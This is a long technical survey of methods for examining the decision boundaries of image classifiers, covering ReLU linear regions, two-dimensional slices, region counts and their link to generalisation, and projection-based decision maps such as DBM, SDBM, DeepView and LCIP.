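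Another network separated pictures of ankle boots from pictures of bags. It had ten hidden units, and Chu and colleagues had required its weights to be non-negative and encouraged them to be sparse. All 8,000 training images fell into three regions:

| Region | Ankle boots | Bags | Accuracy of the region's linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,991 | 3,997 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 100% |

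Giving each region its most common class would label the first region "bag" and misclassify all 3,991 boots in it. Training accuracy would fall from almost 100% to 50.1%. There are few regions, but nearly all of the classification happens inside one of them.

A linear classifier is longer than a label because it has a weight for each of the 784 pixels, but these weights can be displayed as an image. For boots and bags, they highlighted the ankle and heel of the boot and the upper left corner of the bag. For coats and pullovers, which are harder to tell apart, the weights of an ordinary ReLU network looked cluttered. The weights of the non-negative, sparse version were much clearer, and it was almost as accurate on test images (86.7% against 86.8%).

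Cutting each linear region along the decision boundary, as in the five parts of the XOR network, would make the labels exact again. But finding the cuts requires computing the linear classifiers first, and cutting makes the list of regions longer.

### Locally constant networks

In *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks*, Lee and Jaakkola (2020) build *locally constant networks*, which give every input in a linear region the same output. These networks predict from the slopes of a ReLU network, which are constant within each region even though the ReLU network's own output varies.

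In the one-unit example, the slope of h is 0 to the left of x = 0 and 1 to the right. A classifier that predicts the positive class when the slope is 1 gives each region exactly one label. But its boundary is at x = 0, whereas the original classifier's is at x = 1, so the network has to learn with an output that depends only on the slope from the start of training.

These networks can represent the same functions as oblique decision trees. To see the connection, take two ReLUs in separate layers. The first is h₁ = max(0, a·x + b). The second receives both the input and h₁, and it is active when

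c·x + d·h₁ + e > 0.

If the first unit is inactive, h₁ is zero and the second test is c·x + e > 0. If the first unit is active, h₁ equals a·x + b and the second test becomes

(c + d·a)·x + (e + d·b) > 0.

The second unit therefore applies one of two tests, depending on the result of the first. A decision tree of depth 2 does the same, and its four leaves correspond to the four possible combinations of active and inactive units. A chain of M units built like this can have up to 2ᴹ leaves.

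The network stores a tree compactly but doesn't make it easier to read. Twenty units can represent a tree with over a million leaves, and a person checking the labels would still have to read one for each leaf. The tests on different branches also share weights, so in the example, changing c alters the second test on both sides of the tree.

### When regions outnumber the examples

A region's label is useful if it covers many inputs. *Neural Networks Behave as Hash Encoders* (He et al., 2021) reports that, in the networks it studied, almost every linear region contains at most one training example. The pattern of active and inactive units then usually distinguishes each training example from all the others.

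The networks' different sizes may explain why this finding does not match the boots and bags example, where one region held 7,988 training images. Ten ReLUs have at most 1,024 on-off combinations, so 8,000 images have to share regions. In a larger network, two images are in the same region only if every ReLU is on for both or off for both. As a rough illustration, suppose each unit has a 1% chance of treating two similar images differently, independently of the others. The probability that the images share a region is then about 90% with ten units, but only 0.004% with 1,000. The finding should therefore hold for large networks and not for very small ones, but real units are not independent, so this calculation does not give the size at which the change occurs.

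If almost every example has its own region, the labelled list is about as long as the training set, with nearly 50,000 entries for CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. In a network with one hidden layer of 1,000 ReLUs, each entry would need 1,000 on-off values to identify its region, so the list would need about 50 million. The network has only about 3.1 million parameters, and a reader would also need most of them to find where each region lies.

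Such a list would not help much with new inputs either. A new image will often fall into a region that contains no training example, so there is no majority class to use as its label. One could run the network to get a label, but then the list adds nothing. Accuracy on the training images would be misleading, since the label of a lone example in a region always matches that region's majority class. The list would have perfect accuracy on these images even if the network had learned nothing useful.

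Merging neighbouring regions that have the same class would shorten the list and produce the decision regions themselves, but the borders of those regions can have an enormous number of flat pieces. *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (Walker, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that linear regions accumulate along the decision boundary, where a short description would be most useful.

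Walker and colleagues propose summarising regions instead of listing them. They describe the formula in each region by a *centroid*, the sum of the rows of the formula's matrix of slopes. Inputs that the network treats similarly should then have centroids that point in the same direction, even if the inputs lie in different regions. One can compute the centroid for any input without knowing how many regions there are.

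Walker and colleagues warn that a centroid may lie outside its region, and all three centroids in the XOR network do. The region where s is between −1 and 0 has slopes 2 and 2, so its centroid is (2, 2), where s is 4. The other two centroids are (0, 0), for the region where s is below −1, and (−1, −1), for the region where s is above 0. A centroid summarises how the output changes within a region, so it can't serve as an example of the inputs there or show which class the region should have.

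## Two-dimensional slices through trained networks

A large ReLU network has too many linear regions for anyone to read through, but a *slice*, which is a plane through the input space, can show part of its decision boundary. Each point on the plane is a full-size input that the classifier can assign to a class, so colouring the plane by class gives a picture like the iris plot.

### How to make a slice

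Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022), in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, put a plane through three images. An image is a list of numbers, so call the three lists x₁, x₂ and x₃. The differences v₁ = x₂ − x₁ and v₂ = x₃ − x₁ point along the plane, but they are not usually perpendicular. To get perpendicular axes, remove the part of v₂ that runs along v₁:

u = v₂ − ((v₂·v₁) / (v₁·v₁)) v₁.

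Every point on the slice then has the form x₁ + αv₁ + βu, where α and β are its coordinates in the picture. The last step is to classify a grid of these points and colour each one by its predicted class. Somepalli and colleagues used 2,500 points per slice for one of their measurements.

For example, with three features, the points (0, 0, 0), (2, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1) give v₁ = (2, 0, 0) and u = (0, 1, 1). The points on the slice are then (2α, β, β), so the slice covers only inputs whose second and third features are equal.

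Every point inside the triangle between the three images is a blend of them, like a multiple exposure. The network will rarely receive such inputs in use, but Somepalli and colleagues chose these planes because others revealed even less about the network. Slices through images of random pixels, or through photographs with the pixels shuffled, had large, uniform areas of colour, and one network classified all the random-pixel images as birds.

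They also prove that a network's output is nearly constant over most of the input space if it changes slowly enough. Suppose an image has n pixel values between 0 and 1, and the output for a class changes by at most L/√n per unit of distance. For an image of random pixels, the output is then within t of its median with probability at least

1 − L·exp(−2πnt²/L²) / (πt√n).

With n = 3,072, t = 0.1 and L = 10, this is about 92%. With L = 50, the formula gives a negative number, so there is no guarantee. An L of 50 allows the output to go from 0 to 1 over a distance of about 1.1, and the output may change faster than that in networks that can be fooled by tiny alterations. For such networks, the uniform pictures are better evidence than the proof.

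### Computing the boundary exactly

A grid can miss any strip of colour narrower than the gap between its points. *SkelEx and BoundEx* (2023) describes another common method, which moves away from a data point in fixed steps until the class changes. This method can also step over a thin strip. For piecewise-linear networks, such as those made of ReLUs, one can compute the boundary on a slice instead. *Exact Visualization of Deep Neural Network Geometry and Decision Boundary* (Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk, 2022) introduced a method for this, and *SplineCam* (Humayun, Balestriero and colleagues, 2023) describes it in full.

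A ReLU in the first layer switches on or off where w·x + b = 0. Substituting x = x₁ + αv₁ + βu gives

(w·v₁)α + (w·u)β + (w·x₁ + b) = 0,

which is a straight line in the picture. *On the Expected Complexity of Maxout Networks* (2021) treats this substitution as an extra linear layer that turns the two coordinates into a full-size input.

The lines from the first layer cut the slice into straight-sided pieces. Within each piece, the first layer computes a single affine function, so the units of the second layer also switch along straight lines there. These lines cut the piece further, and the method repeats this for each later layer. Within each final piece, every class score is an affine function of α and β, so any two scores tie along a straight line. The decision boundary consists of the parts of these lines where the tied classes have the highest score.

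Suppose the first layer has one unit, h = max(0, α), and a later unit computes g = max(0, β + h − 1). The network predicts the positive class when g is above 0.5. To the left of α = 0, h is zero, so the later unit switches on at β = 1. To the right, h equals α, so it switches on at β = 1 − α. The line where it switches on therefore bends at α = 0, where the first unit switches on. The decision boundary bends there too, following β = 1.5 on the left and β = 1.5 − α on the right.

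Working on a plane keeps the number of pieces manageable, because n lines divide a plane into at most 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 pieces. For an untrained layer with 1,000 units and 8,002 inputs, Humayun and colleagues found 132,569 pieces on one slice in 134 seconds. For a convolutional network that distinguished tabby cats from Egyptian cats, three slices had between 60,455 and 119,895 pieces, and each took 5 to 14 minutes to compute.

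The method can also produce images that lie exactly on the boundary. In a network trained on Fashion-MNIST, images from the boundary between tops and trousers had features of both. In an MNIST network, some images from the boundary between 2 and 3 clearly looked like a 3, so the boundary was probably in the wrong place there. All of these are blends of the three images that define the slice, so they may not be typical of the boundary elsewhere.

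The result is exact, up to rounding error, only for piecewise-linear networks. In their experiments with VGG16, a large image network, Humayun and colleagues replaced the layers that keep the largest of several neighbouring values, so those results apply to the modified network.

An exact slice can still miss the boundary. In one series of pictures of the cat classifier during training, the boundary left the slice between epochs 100 and 150 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). Unless the network had stopped distinguishing the two breeds, its boundary was still elsewhere in the input space. A network with only two inputs doesn't have this problem, because the slice is the whole input space. *Expressivity Saturation* (2026) uses such exact pictures to show a small network failing to form a useful boundary for 10,000 randomly labelled points.

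Humayun and colleagues suggest that a single slice might be enough to describe the linear regions near an image. They cut 20 slices in random directions through each of five images. The average region size varied 13 to 30 times less between slices than individual region sizes did within the most varied slice. But averages vary less than individual values, and averaging 400 independent values would reduce the variation 20-fold. The test also did not measure how the decision boundary changes from one slice to another.

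### Two islands can be one piece

Each point on a slice is coloured by the class the full classifier gives it. If a path on the slice joins two points without changing colour, it also joins them in the full input space without changing class. A single patch of colour therefore belongs to one connected piece of that class's decision region.

Two separate patches, however, may also belong to one piece. Take a ring-shaped solid, like a doughnut, made of all the points within a distance of 1 from a circle of radius 3:

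(√(x² + y²) − 3)² + z² ≤ 1.

The plane y = 0 contains the ring's axis. On this plane the condition becomes (|x| − 3)² + z² ≤ 1, which describes two discs of radius 1, centred at x = 3 and x = −3. Any path between the discs on this slice must leave the solid, because it crosses x = 0, where the left-hand side is at least 9. In three dimensions, the half-circle (3 cos θ, 3 sin θ, 0), with θ going from 0° to 180°, joins their centres and stays inside the solid.

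In the same solid, the slice at z = 0 is a flat ring, and the plane z = 2 misses the solid completely. Someone who saw only one slice could think that the class has two pieces, one piece or none, depending on the slice.

Slices are no more reliable for detecting holes. The doughnut has a hole that does not appear in either of the two discs. Conversely, a slice through the centre of a hollow ball with a thick shell shows a ring, which has a hole, even though the shell is simply connected, like the surface of a sphere.

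Even the connected regions of Sapkota and Bhattarai's invertible classifier can appear as separate pieces in a two-dimensional slice. In the earlier parabola example, the region below y = x² is connected, but the line y = 0.5 crosses it in two separate parts, where x < −0.71 and where x > 0.71.

A convex region can't appear as two separate islands on a slice, because the straight line between any two of its points on the slice stays within both the region and the slice. Two islands of the same class therefore show that the class's decision region is not convex. If a class consists of three Voronoi cells with centres in the input space, no slice can contain more than three islands of that class, because each cell is convex.

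Finding out whether two islands are really separate requires looking outside the slice, as *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers* (2026) does when it tests whether loops have holes.

### How far away the boundary looks

Every boundary point on a slice is also a boundary point in the full space. The distance from an image to the boundary on a slice is therefore never less than the true distance, but it can be much greater.

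Suppose the boundary near an image x₀ is flat and lies at a distance d, and let w be the vector of length 1 that points straight at it. The boundary is then the set of points where w·(x − x₀) = d. Take a slice through x₀ along two perpendicular directions of length 1, u₁ and u₂. Its points are x₀ + αu₁ + βu₂, so the boundary on the slice is the line

α(w·u₁) + β(w·u₂) = d.

The distance from x₀ to this line is d/c, where

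c = √((w·u₁)² + (w·u₂)²).

The number c is the length of w's projection onto the slice. A CIFAR image has 3,072 numbers, and the squares of w's components along 3,072 perpendicular directions add up to 1. The square of w's component along a randomly chosen direction is therefore 1/3,072 on average, and the squares for the slice's two directions add up to 2/3,072 on average. A typical c is the square root of this, about 2.6%, so the boundary looks about 39 times as far away in the slice as it is.

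Random slices vary a lot around this figure. In half of them, the boundary appears at more than 47 times its true distance, and in 90% of all slices the factor is between 23 and 173.

This can make a network look much more robust than it is. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the boundary is at a distance of 0.2. Changing every value by 0.0036, less than one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels, is enough to reach it if the changes are in the right direction. On a typical random slice, the boundary appears at a distance of about 7.8, which corresponds to changing each value by about 0.14, or 36 brightness levels.

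Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, prove the general rule for flat boundaries. In D dimensions, the nearest boundary point within a random m-dimensional subspace is about √(D/m) times as far away as the nearest one overall, though this ratio varies widely when m is small. They extend the rule to slightly curved boundaries, but for a slice through CIFAR images, their proof requires a very flat boundary, with a radius of curvature at least 7,680 times its distance from the image. They report that their estimates matched measurements on deep networks, so the rule probably holds beyond the cases their proof covers.

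If one direction of the slice is w, c is 1 and the boundary appears at its true distance. An *adversarial direction* approximates w, and one finds it by searching for the smallest change that alters the predicted class. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) shows four slices near one data point. The boundary is strongly curved in two of them, flat in another, and very far away in the one with random directions. *Interpreting and Evaluating Neural Network Robustness* (2019) found a similar contrast between random and adversarial directions in a CIFAR-10 network with 90% accuracy.

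A slice along an adversarial direction isn't typical, because the boundary is much farther away in most other directions. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026), Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues therefore measure distances in many more than two dimensions at a time.

### Comparing networks on many slices

A single slice depends heavily on the choice of plane, but averages over hundreds of slices can show consistent differences between networks. Somepalli and colleagues trained the same kind of network several times from different random starting points. For each pair of networks, they measured the share of points on 500 slices through CIFAR-10 training images that both networks assigned to the same class.

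The supplement to *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?* compares this score with agreement on ordinary test images and on test images altered by cropping, rotation, blurring and similar changes:

| Network | Agreement on test images (%) | Agreement on altered test images (%) | Agreement on slices (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-30 | 96.2 | 84.8 | 86.6 |
| ResNet-18 | 96.0 | 84.0 | 83.7 |
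| ViT | 86.9 | 78.4 | 75.1 |
| MLP-Mixer | 82.6 | 69.9 | 66.5 |

WideResNet-30 and ResNet-18 are convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the image. ViT and MLP-Mixer process an image as a set of patches. Two ResNet-18 networks predict different classes for 4% of the test images but for 16% of the points on the slices. As in the XOR example, networks with similar predictions on the data can have different boundaries elsewhere. All three measures rank the networks in the same order, so that ranking does not require slices.

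In the slices, different convolutional networks had similar boundaries, whereas ViT, MLP-Mixer and a fully connected network differed from them and from each other. With the same training method, MLP-Mixer was more accurate than ViT (82.0% against 75.5%) but less consistent from one run to the next.

Somepalli and colleagues also counted the connected patches of a single class on each slice and averaged the count over 1,000 slices. They call this average the *fragmentation score*, and later work calls it the *region count*. They used it to study *double descent*, in which test error first falls as a network gets larger, then rises, then falls again. They trained ResNet-18 networks of different widths on CIFAR-10 with 20% of the training labels deliberately wrong. A setting k controls the width, or number of filters per layer, and is 64 in the standard network.

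Test error peaked at about k = 10, where the networks were just large enough to fit most of the training data. The region count also peaked sharply near this width, and two networks trained from different starting points agreed less there than at other widths. With correct labels, the region count had a smaller peak at about k = 7.

Wrong labels could increase test error in two ways. A network has to put a patch of the wrong class around each mislabelled image, and it may develop many other patches it doesn't need. To separate these effects, Somepalli and colleagues measured the distance from 5,000 training images to the boundary in random directions. Above k = 10, the distance increased even for mislabelled images, but test error fell. They conclude that unnecessary patches cause most of the peak in error. The region counts support this, because the widest networks fitted almost all the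 wrong labels with fewer patches. The distances are weaker evidence, because random directions can miss a boundary that is close in only a few directions.

### Region counts and generalisation

The double-descent experiments link fragmentation to test error mainly for networks of different widths. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested the link across many training settings in *Understanding Nonlinear Implicit Bias via Region Counts in Input Space*. Their main measurement counts regions along lines instead of planes. They classify 200 points on the line between two random training images and count the unbroken stretches with a single predicted class. Each region count is an average over 100 such lines.

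They trained three kinds of image network on CIFAR-10, namely ResNet18, EfficientNetB0 and SENet18. For each, they tried all 27 combinations of these settings, with three training runs per combination:

| Setting | Values |
|---|---|
| Learning rate (the size of each training step) | 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 |
| Batch size (the number of images used for each step) | 256, 512, 1,024 |
| Weight decay (the strength of a penalty on large weights) | 10⁻⁵, 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁷ |

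They compared the counts with the *generalisation gap*, the difference between a network's error on training data and its error on test data. The correlation was 0.98 within each kind of network and 0.93 across all three, where 1 would put every point on a rising straight line. Higher learning rates and smaller batches gave fewer regions and smaller gaps.

After training, the ResNet18 networks averaged 3.26 regions per line, only about 1.4 more than the minimum for a network that fits its training data. That minimum is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.9, because two random CIFAR-10 images belong to the same class about 10% of the time and a line between images of different classes needs at least two regions.

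Li and colleagues checked whether the result depends on using lines. The correlations were between 0.84 and 0.99 with nine kinds of network and subspaces of two to five dimensions, and between 0.78 and 0.99 for lines that start at a training image and run in a random direction. On other datasets, they ranged from 0.84 to 0.98 for CIFAR-100 and from 0.78 to 0.97 for ImageNet.

These checks make it unlikely that the correlation is an artifact of one kind of slice. However, the region count is not the number of connected regions in the full input space, because regions that are separate on a line can join outside it. Li and colleagues draw an example in which a line crosses five regions but the plane containing it has only three.

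The correlation also appeared only late in training:

| Epoch | Correlation | Average generalisation gap (percentage points) | Average region count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | −0.53 | 11.2 | 3.14 |
| 40 | −0.29 | 7.3 | 3.02 |
| 60 | 0.35 | 18.2 | 3.10 |
| 80 | 0.77 | 26.7 | 3.22 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 30.4 | 3.25 |
| 200 | 0.98 | 31.6 | 3.26 |

Between epochs 20 and 200, the average gap almost tripled while the average region count rose by only 4%. The count is therefore a poor guide to how the gap changes during training, though it can help compare fully trained networks.

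A given region count also does not always correspond to the same gap. When Li and colleagues trained on randomly cropped and flipped images, the correlation remained high, but the whole curve shifted. Estimating a network's gap from its region count therefore requires results from other networks trained in a similar way.

The correlation does not establish whether fewer regions cause better generalisation, because the learning rate and batch size could affect both separately. Only three learning rates were used, so if they explain most of the variation, the 27 combinations may form three clusters. The correlation could then be high even if region count and generalisation were unrelated within each cluster. Reporting the correlation separately for each learning rate would test this. Penalising extra regions during training, with the other settings fixed, would test causation more directly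 by showing whether the generalisation gap shrinks. Li and colleagues suggest using region counts to design such penalties but leave this to future work.

Li and colleagues partly explain the effect of the learning rate, using networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs. Each ReLU can switch at most once along the straight line between two images, so a network with few active units can't change class many times along it. Large training steps are stable only where the error changes gently with the weights, and they show that this limits the number of active units. Their upper limit on the region count is proportional to the number of training examples divided by the learning rate. This explains why higher learning rates could lead to fewer regions, but with 50,000 training images the limit is too loose to explain counts of about three.

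## Two-dimensional maps made by projection

A *decision map* shows the whole dataset in one picture, whereas a slice through three images leaves out nearly all the others. It arranges the inputs on a plane, with similar ones close together, and colours the space between them with the classifier's predictions. The plane is added after training, and the classifier still uses every feature. Sapkota and Bhattarai also coloured a plane in one of their designs, but that classifier chose its regions using only the plane's two coordinates.

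### How to make a decision map

Utrecht University's *Constructing Classifier Decision Boundary Maps* gives the recipe of Alexandru Telea's research group:

1. Project the data to a plane, so that each input becomes a dot.
2. For every pixel, compute a full-size input with an *inverse projection*, a function that goes from the plane back to the input space.
3. Run the classifier on that input.
4. Colour the pixel by the predicted class.

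Common projections include t-SNE and UMAP, which are designed to keep each input's nearest neighbours nearby on the plane. t-SNE places only the inputs it is given, so the pixels between the dots have no corresponding inputs. The group's *decision boundary maps* (DBM) fill these gaps with a neural network, trained on each dot's position and original input, that produces an input for any position. A later version, SDBM, learns the projection and its inverse together.

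For example, suppose a dataset has three features and its points lie near the bowl x₃ = x₁² + x₂². The projection keeps x₁ and x₂ and drops x₃. A good inverse would send the pixel (u, v) to the point (u, v, u² + v²) on the bowl. If the classifier predicts the positive class whenever x₃ is above 1, its boundary is the plane x₃ = 1. On the map, this boundary appears as the circle u² + v² = 1, with the negative class inside. The circle is correct for inputs on the bowl, but it doesn't show the boundary's shape in the three-dimensional input space.

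### Where the errors come from

A projection can send different inputs to the same point on the map. In the bowl example, (0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 5) both go to the centre. The second is positive, but the pixel there has the negative colour because the inverse returns only the first. *LCIP* (Wang, Dennig and colleagues, 2026) shows a real case in a map of animal photographs, where some cats and wild animals overlap although they are separable in the full data.

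Projection also changes distances. At most three points in a plane can all be equally far apart, but a space with 784 dimensions allows 785, so a projection often has to stretch or squeeze some distances. On the bowl, the points (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (2, 0, 4) are each one unit from the next on the map, but the real distances are about 1.4 and 3.2. A wide area of one colour therefore does not mean that the inputs there are far from the boundary. Telea's group addresses this by shading each pixel according to its distance from the nearest boundary in the full input space. Flat slices avoid the problem because they preserve distances within the plane.

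Another error arises when the inverse projection does not map a dot back to the input it came from, so the colour under the dot belongs to a different input. One can measure this error only at the dots, because the points between them have no original input to compare with.

Even a perfect inverse gives only one input per pixel. In the example, these inputs make up the surface of the bowl, and the map shows nothing about the rest of the space. If the classifier's rule were x₃ > −1, the boundary would lie below the bowl and the whole map would be one colour.

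A convex decision region can appear as two separate islands on a decision map, which cannot happen on a flat slice. For example, if the data lie near the valley x₃ = x₁², the rule x₃ > 1 produces two strips on the map, where u < −1 and where u > 1, even though the positive region is everything above a flat plane and therefore convex. A single patch of colour still belongs to one connected piece of the region if the inverse has no jumps.

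### DeepView

Ordinary projections can preserve differences that hardly matter to the classifier, such as the brightness of a photograph. Schulz, Hinder and Hammer (2019), in *DeepView*, therefore use the classifier's own outputs to calculate the distances between inputs. To compare x and y, they place evenly spaced points p₀, …, pₙ on the straight line between them and add up two kinds of change:

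d(x, y) ≈ Σᵢ [(1 − λ)·J(f(pᵢ₋₁), f(pᵢ)) + λ·|pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁|].

Here f gives the class probabilities, and J is the *Jensen–Shannon distance*, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. It is 0 for identical predictions and about 0.83 for two predictions that give probability 1 to different classes. Schulz and colleagues set λ, the share of the ordinary distance, to 0.65.

Comparing only the two ends would miss any class in between. If the prediction switches abruptly from A to B and back to A along the line, the two ends have the same class, but each switch adds 0.83 to the sum of the J terms. Two inputs of the same class therefore tend to be further apart on the map if the line between them crosses another class.

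The exact distance uses the shortest path of any shape, and the straight line is a faster approximation. With this approximation, DeepView may draw the two tips of a horseshoe-shaped region as separate regions, even though a curved path joins them.

DeepView then arranges the dots with a version of UMAP. To map a pixel back to an input, it takes a weighted average of full-size reference inputs, giving more weight to those whose positions are closer to the pixel.

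Schulz and colleagues tested DeepView on 300 CIFAR-10 images and a network with 91.7% accuracy. An image's five nearest dots on the map correctly predicted the class the network gave it for 96.3% of images, compared with 18.3% when UMAP used ordinary distances. The map matches the classifier closely, but this is partly because its distances depend on the classifier's predictions. Neatly separated colours on a DeepView map are therefore weak evidence that the classes are far apart in the input space.

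They also compared the network's prediction for each image with the background colour at its dot. The two agreed for 99.5% of the images used to fit the map, but for only 83.3% of the others (75 out of 90, if those were the remaining 30% of the images). On Fashion-MNIST, the figures were 98.6% and 95.0%.

### Measuring the surface

The output of a smooth function of two numbers can move in at most two independent directions at any point, so a smooth inverse projection can produce at most a surface. Wang and Telea (2024), in *Fundamental Limitations of Inverse Projections and Decision Maps*, point out that non-smooth functions can fill more of the space, as Peano's space-filling curve fills a square, so they measured what existing methods do.

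One experiment used three features of the iris data and two of the three flower types, so that the whole input space could be drawn. It applied DBM, SDBM and DeepView to six kinds of trained classifier. Every map came from a surface that cut across the true boundary roughly at right angles, and the line between two colours on the map was where the surface crossed that boundary. For a decision tree, one class filled two separate blocks of the space, but only the DBM map showed two pieces.

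For data with more features, Wang and Telea estimated how many dimensions the points fill locally. They took each point's 120 nearest neighbours and counted how many perpendicular directions account for 95% of the variance among them. Points on a flat sheet give a value of at most 2. The datasets, with 5,000 examples each, were three artificial sets of round clusters, a set of smartphone sensor recordings called HAR, and MNIST. The table compares the original data with the same data after projection to the plane and back:

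| | Clusters, 10 features | Clusters, 30 features | Clusters, 100 features | HAR, 561 features | MNIST, 784 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 9.67 | 26.05 | 66.13 | 54.01 | 53.33 |
| DBM | 2.37 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.94 | 3.85 |
| SDBM | 2.07 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.02 | 1.96 |
| DeepView | 3.74 | 3.58 | 3.67 | 6.85 | 6.02 |

The values for the original data are rough. The clusters with 100 features should have a value of 100, and earlier studies estimated values between 13 and 33 for MNIST. But even the lowest of those MNIST estimates is more than twice the highest value for a map.

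Wang and Telea then repeated the measurement on the inputs corresponding to 500 × 500 pixels. For DBM and SDBM, the result was exactly 2 almost everywhere. DeepView averaged 2.2, with values up to 9 near some data points. When they sampled two of these areas more finely, the values fell to about 2. DeepView's surface is crumpled, so it seems thicker when the sample points are far apart.

### Which maps to trust

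Wang and Telea extended the comparison to six inverse projections in *Investigating Desirable Properties of Inverse Projections and Decision Maps*. With three features of the iris data, they mapped logistic regression, whose boundary between two classes is always flat. Only iMDS drew it as a straight line. The other methods drew curves, and two of them, DeepView and iLAMP, split classes into disconnected pieces. None of the six maps showed the decision tree's two separate blocks. DBM used a different projection this time, which may be why it no longer showed them.

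The method that drew the straight line failed on larger data, where its reconstructions of MNIST digits were essentially noise. Their measured dimension was almost 29, far above the other methods' values, because the noise spread in many directions. A high dimension alone therefore does not show that a map covers the data well.

The remaining methods trade smoothness against accuracy at the data points. iLAMP reproduces every data point exactly, but its surface is broken into pieces. DBM and SDBM have smooth surfaces that only pass near the data. Wang and Telea recommend DBM, SDBM and a method based on radial basis functions, which passes through every data point and is still fairly smooth.

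The recommendation rests partly on how smooth the maps look, and the researchers acknowledge that testing the maps in practical work would give a stronger ranking. They also measured how far the computed input jumps from one pixel to the next. In DBM and SDBM maps, the largest jumps tend to occur along the decision boundaries, so these maps sample the input space most sparsely around the lines a reader is most likely to study.

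Wang, Machado and Telea (2023) had earlier compared DBM, SDBM and DeepView in *Quantitative and Qualitative Comparison of Decision Map Techniques for Explaining Classification Models*, and also found that none was consistently best on all measures. One of the measures was the distance from each pixel's input to the nearest data point. Displaying this distance beside the map would show which parts of the map are far from any data.

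### Moving the surface

LCIP, short for loss-controlled inverse projection, lets a user move the surface through the input space. An encoder network produces a code z of 16 numbers that summarises what the projection lost about each input. A decoder network reconstructs the input from z and the input's position on the map. During training, a third network learns to predict the position from z, while the encoder learns to make that prediction inaccurate, so that z does not repeat what the map already contains. In a t-SNE map of MNIST, the position mainly determines the digit, and z determines the style of handwriting.

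For a pixel without a dot, LCIP estimates z from the codes of the data points. The user can then choose a pixel p₀ and a target image with code z*, and pull the surface towards the target with a slider α. The code at each pixel p becomes

z(p) + α·exp(−|p − p₀|² / (2σ²))·(z* − z(p₀)).

The exponential is 1 at the chosen pixel, 0.61 at a distance of σ and 0.01 at 3σ. The surface therefore bulges around the chosen pixel and barely changes far from it.

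In the bowl example, suppose a slider raises the whole surface by h. The boundary on the map becomes u² + v² = 1 − h, a circle that shrinks as h increases and vanishes at h = 1. Someone moving the slider would learn that the true boundary is one unit above the bottom of the bowl, which the original map does not show.

Wang and colleagues tested how much the code z repeats information already in the map. On MNIST with UMAP, a separate network predicting map position from z explained only 3% of the variation in position, compared with 90% when they trained LCIP without the third network. On Fashion-MNIST it still explained 20%, so z was not fully separated from map position there.

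They also measured the dimension of the inputs that LCIP produces and found that it was about 2 with the slider fixed and about 3 when they combined the results for 50 slider settings. This increase is expected because one slider adds one direction. More targets can add more directions, but the decoder receives only 2 + 16 = 18 numbers, so its outputs can fill at most 18 dimensions of MNIST's 784-dimensional input space. The user still sees only one surface at a time.

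Wang and colleagues say that LCIP cannot go beyond the range of its data. For example, it usually could not give a cat a dog's protruding tongue, probably because the data had too few examples of this. LCIP is also designed to produce realistic inputs, so it would probably miss many boundaries that an image crosses only after an unnatural adversarial change.

Their example of a movable decision map uses artificial data with three features, so one can draw the surface and check where it goes. They also ran a study with 15 students and researchers in visualisation, but it tested LCIP's animal pictures instead of decision maps. Participants correctly identified pictures as real or generated only 39.67% of the time, which is worse than guessing, partly because the generated ones looked cleaner. All of them used the slider to make a dog smile. The study is good evidence that the pictures look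 realistic, but it does not show whether a movable map helps people understand a classifier.

### Backgrounds that the classifier did not produce

Each pixel's colour on a decision map is the classifier's prediction for some full-size input, but some similar-looking pictures have a background from another source.

*Linguistic Firewall* (Alsheich, Peleg and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that sends each query to one of several AI agents. The system turns the query into a list z of 768 numbers and gives each agent a score w·z. For one agent, the paper draws the boundary where this score crosses a threshold. The boundary is flat in the 768-dimensional space but looks curved in the picture.

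To make the picture, they reduced each query to two coordinates, one that separates the agent's successes from its failures and one along which the queries vary most. They trained a second classifier, a support vector machine that can draw curved boundaries, on these two-dimensional points. The background shows this classifier's predictions. They explain this in their appendix and call the curve a visual artifact, but a reader who saw only the figure and its caption could easily conclude that the rule itself is curved.

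A map made by projection may have no correct boundary line. If the rule is x₁ + x₃ > 0 and the map shows only x₁ and x₂, every point on the map corresponds to inputs of both classes, because x₃ can have any value. A second classifier can only indicate which class is more common among the data nearby. A flat slice would show a straight line wherever it crossed the boundary, but most queries would lie off the slice. The paper's success rates for attacks come from running the system, so the map does not affect them.

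Language models make the space between data points even harder to interpret. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Potential Surface*, treat every possible output text as a class. A prompt is on the decision boundary if its two most probable outputs are equally probable. They measure how far a prompt is from such a tie with

Φ(x) = (log P(y₁|x) − log P(y₂|x))²,

where y₁ and y₂ are the two most probable outputs for prompt x. Probabilities of 0.02 and 0.01 give Φ = 0.48, and a tie gives 0. One model they discuss has about 10¹⁶⁹’⁷⁹⁰ possible outputs, so they sample K outputs for each prompt and compare the two most probable ones in the sample.

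Their limits on the error apply to this estimate of Φ at a given prompt, so they do not depend on how anyone draws the surface. A picture that fills in the space between prompts would need separate evidence, since a point halfway between two prompts may not correspond to any prompt. The samples can also miss an important output. One with a probability of 1% has a 37% chance of not appearing among 100 samples.

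### What the maps are good for

Decision maps are useful for finding inputs to examine. A reader who notices an odd pixel on a map can display the input behind it and run the classifier on that input again. Espadoto, Appleby and colleagues (2021), in *UnProjection*, describe this kind of querying as a way to explore projections. Utrecht University's maps also help readers choose where to start by marking misclassified inputs with white dots and showing which areas are close to a boundary.

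DeepView led to two such findings. Schulz and colleagues added an adversarial picture of a ship to the CIFAR-10 images. On the map, the picture lay in a small pocket of the class "car" surrounded by "ship". They generated images from positions across the pocket, and all looked like similar ships, though the network's prediction changed from ship to car and back.

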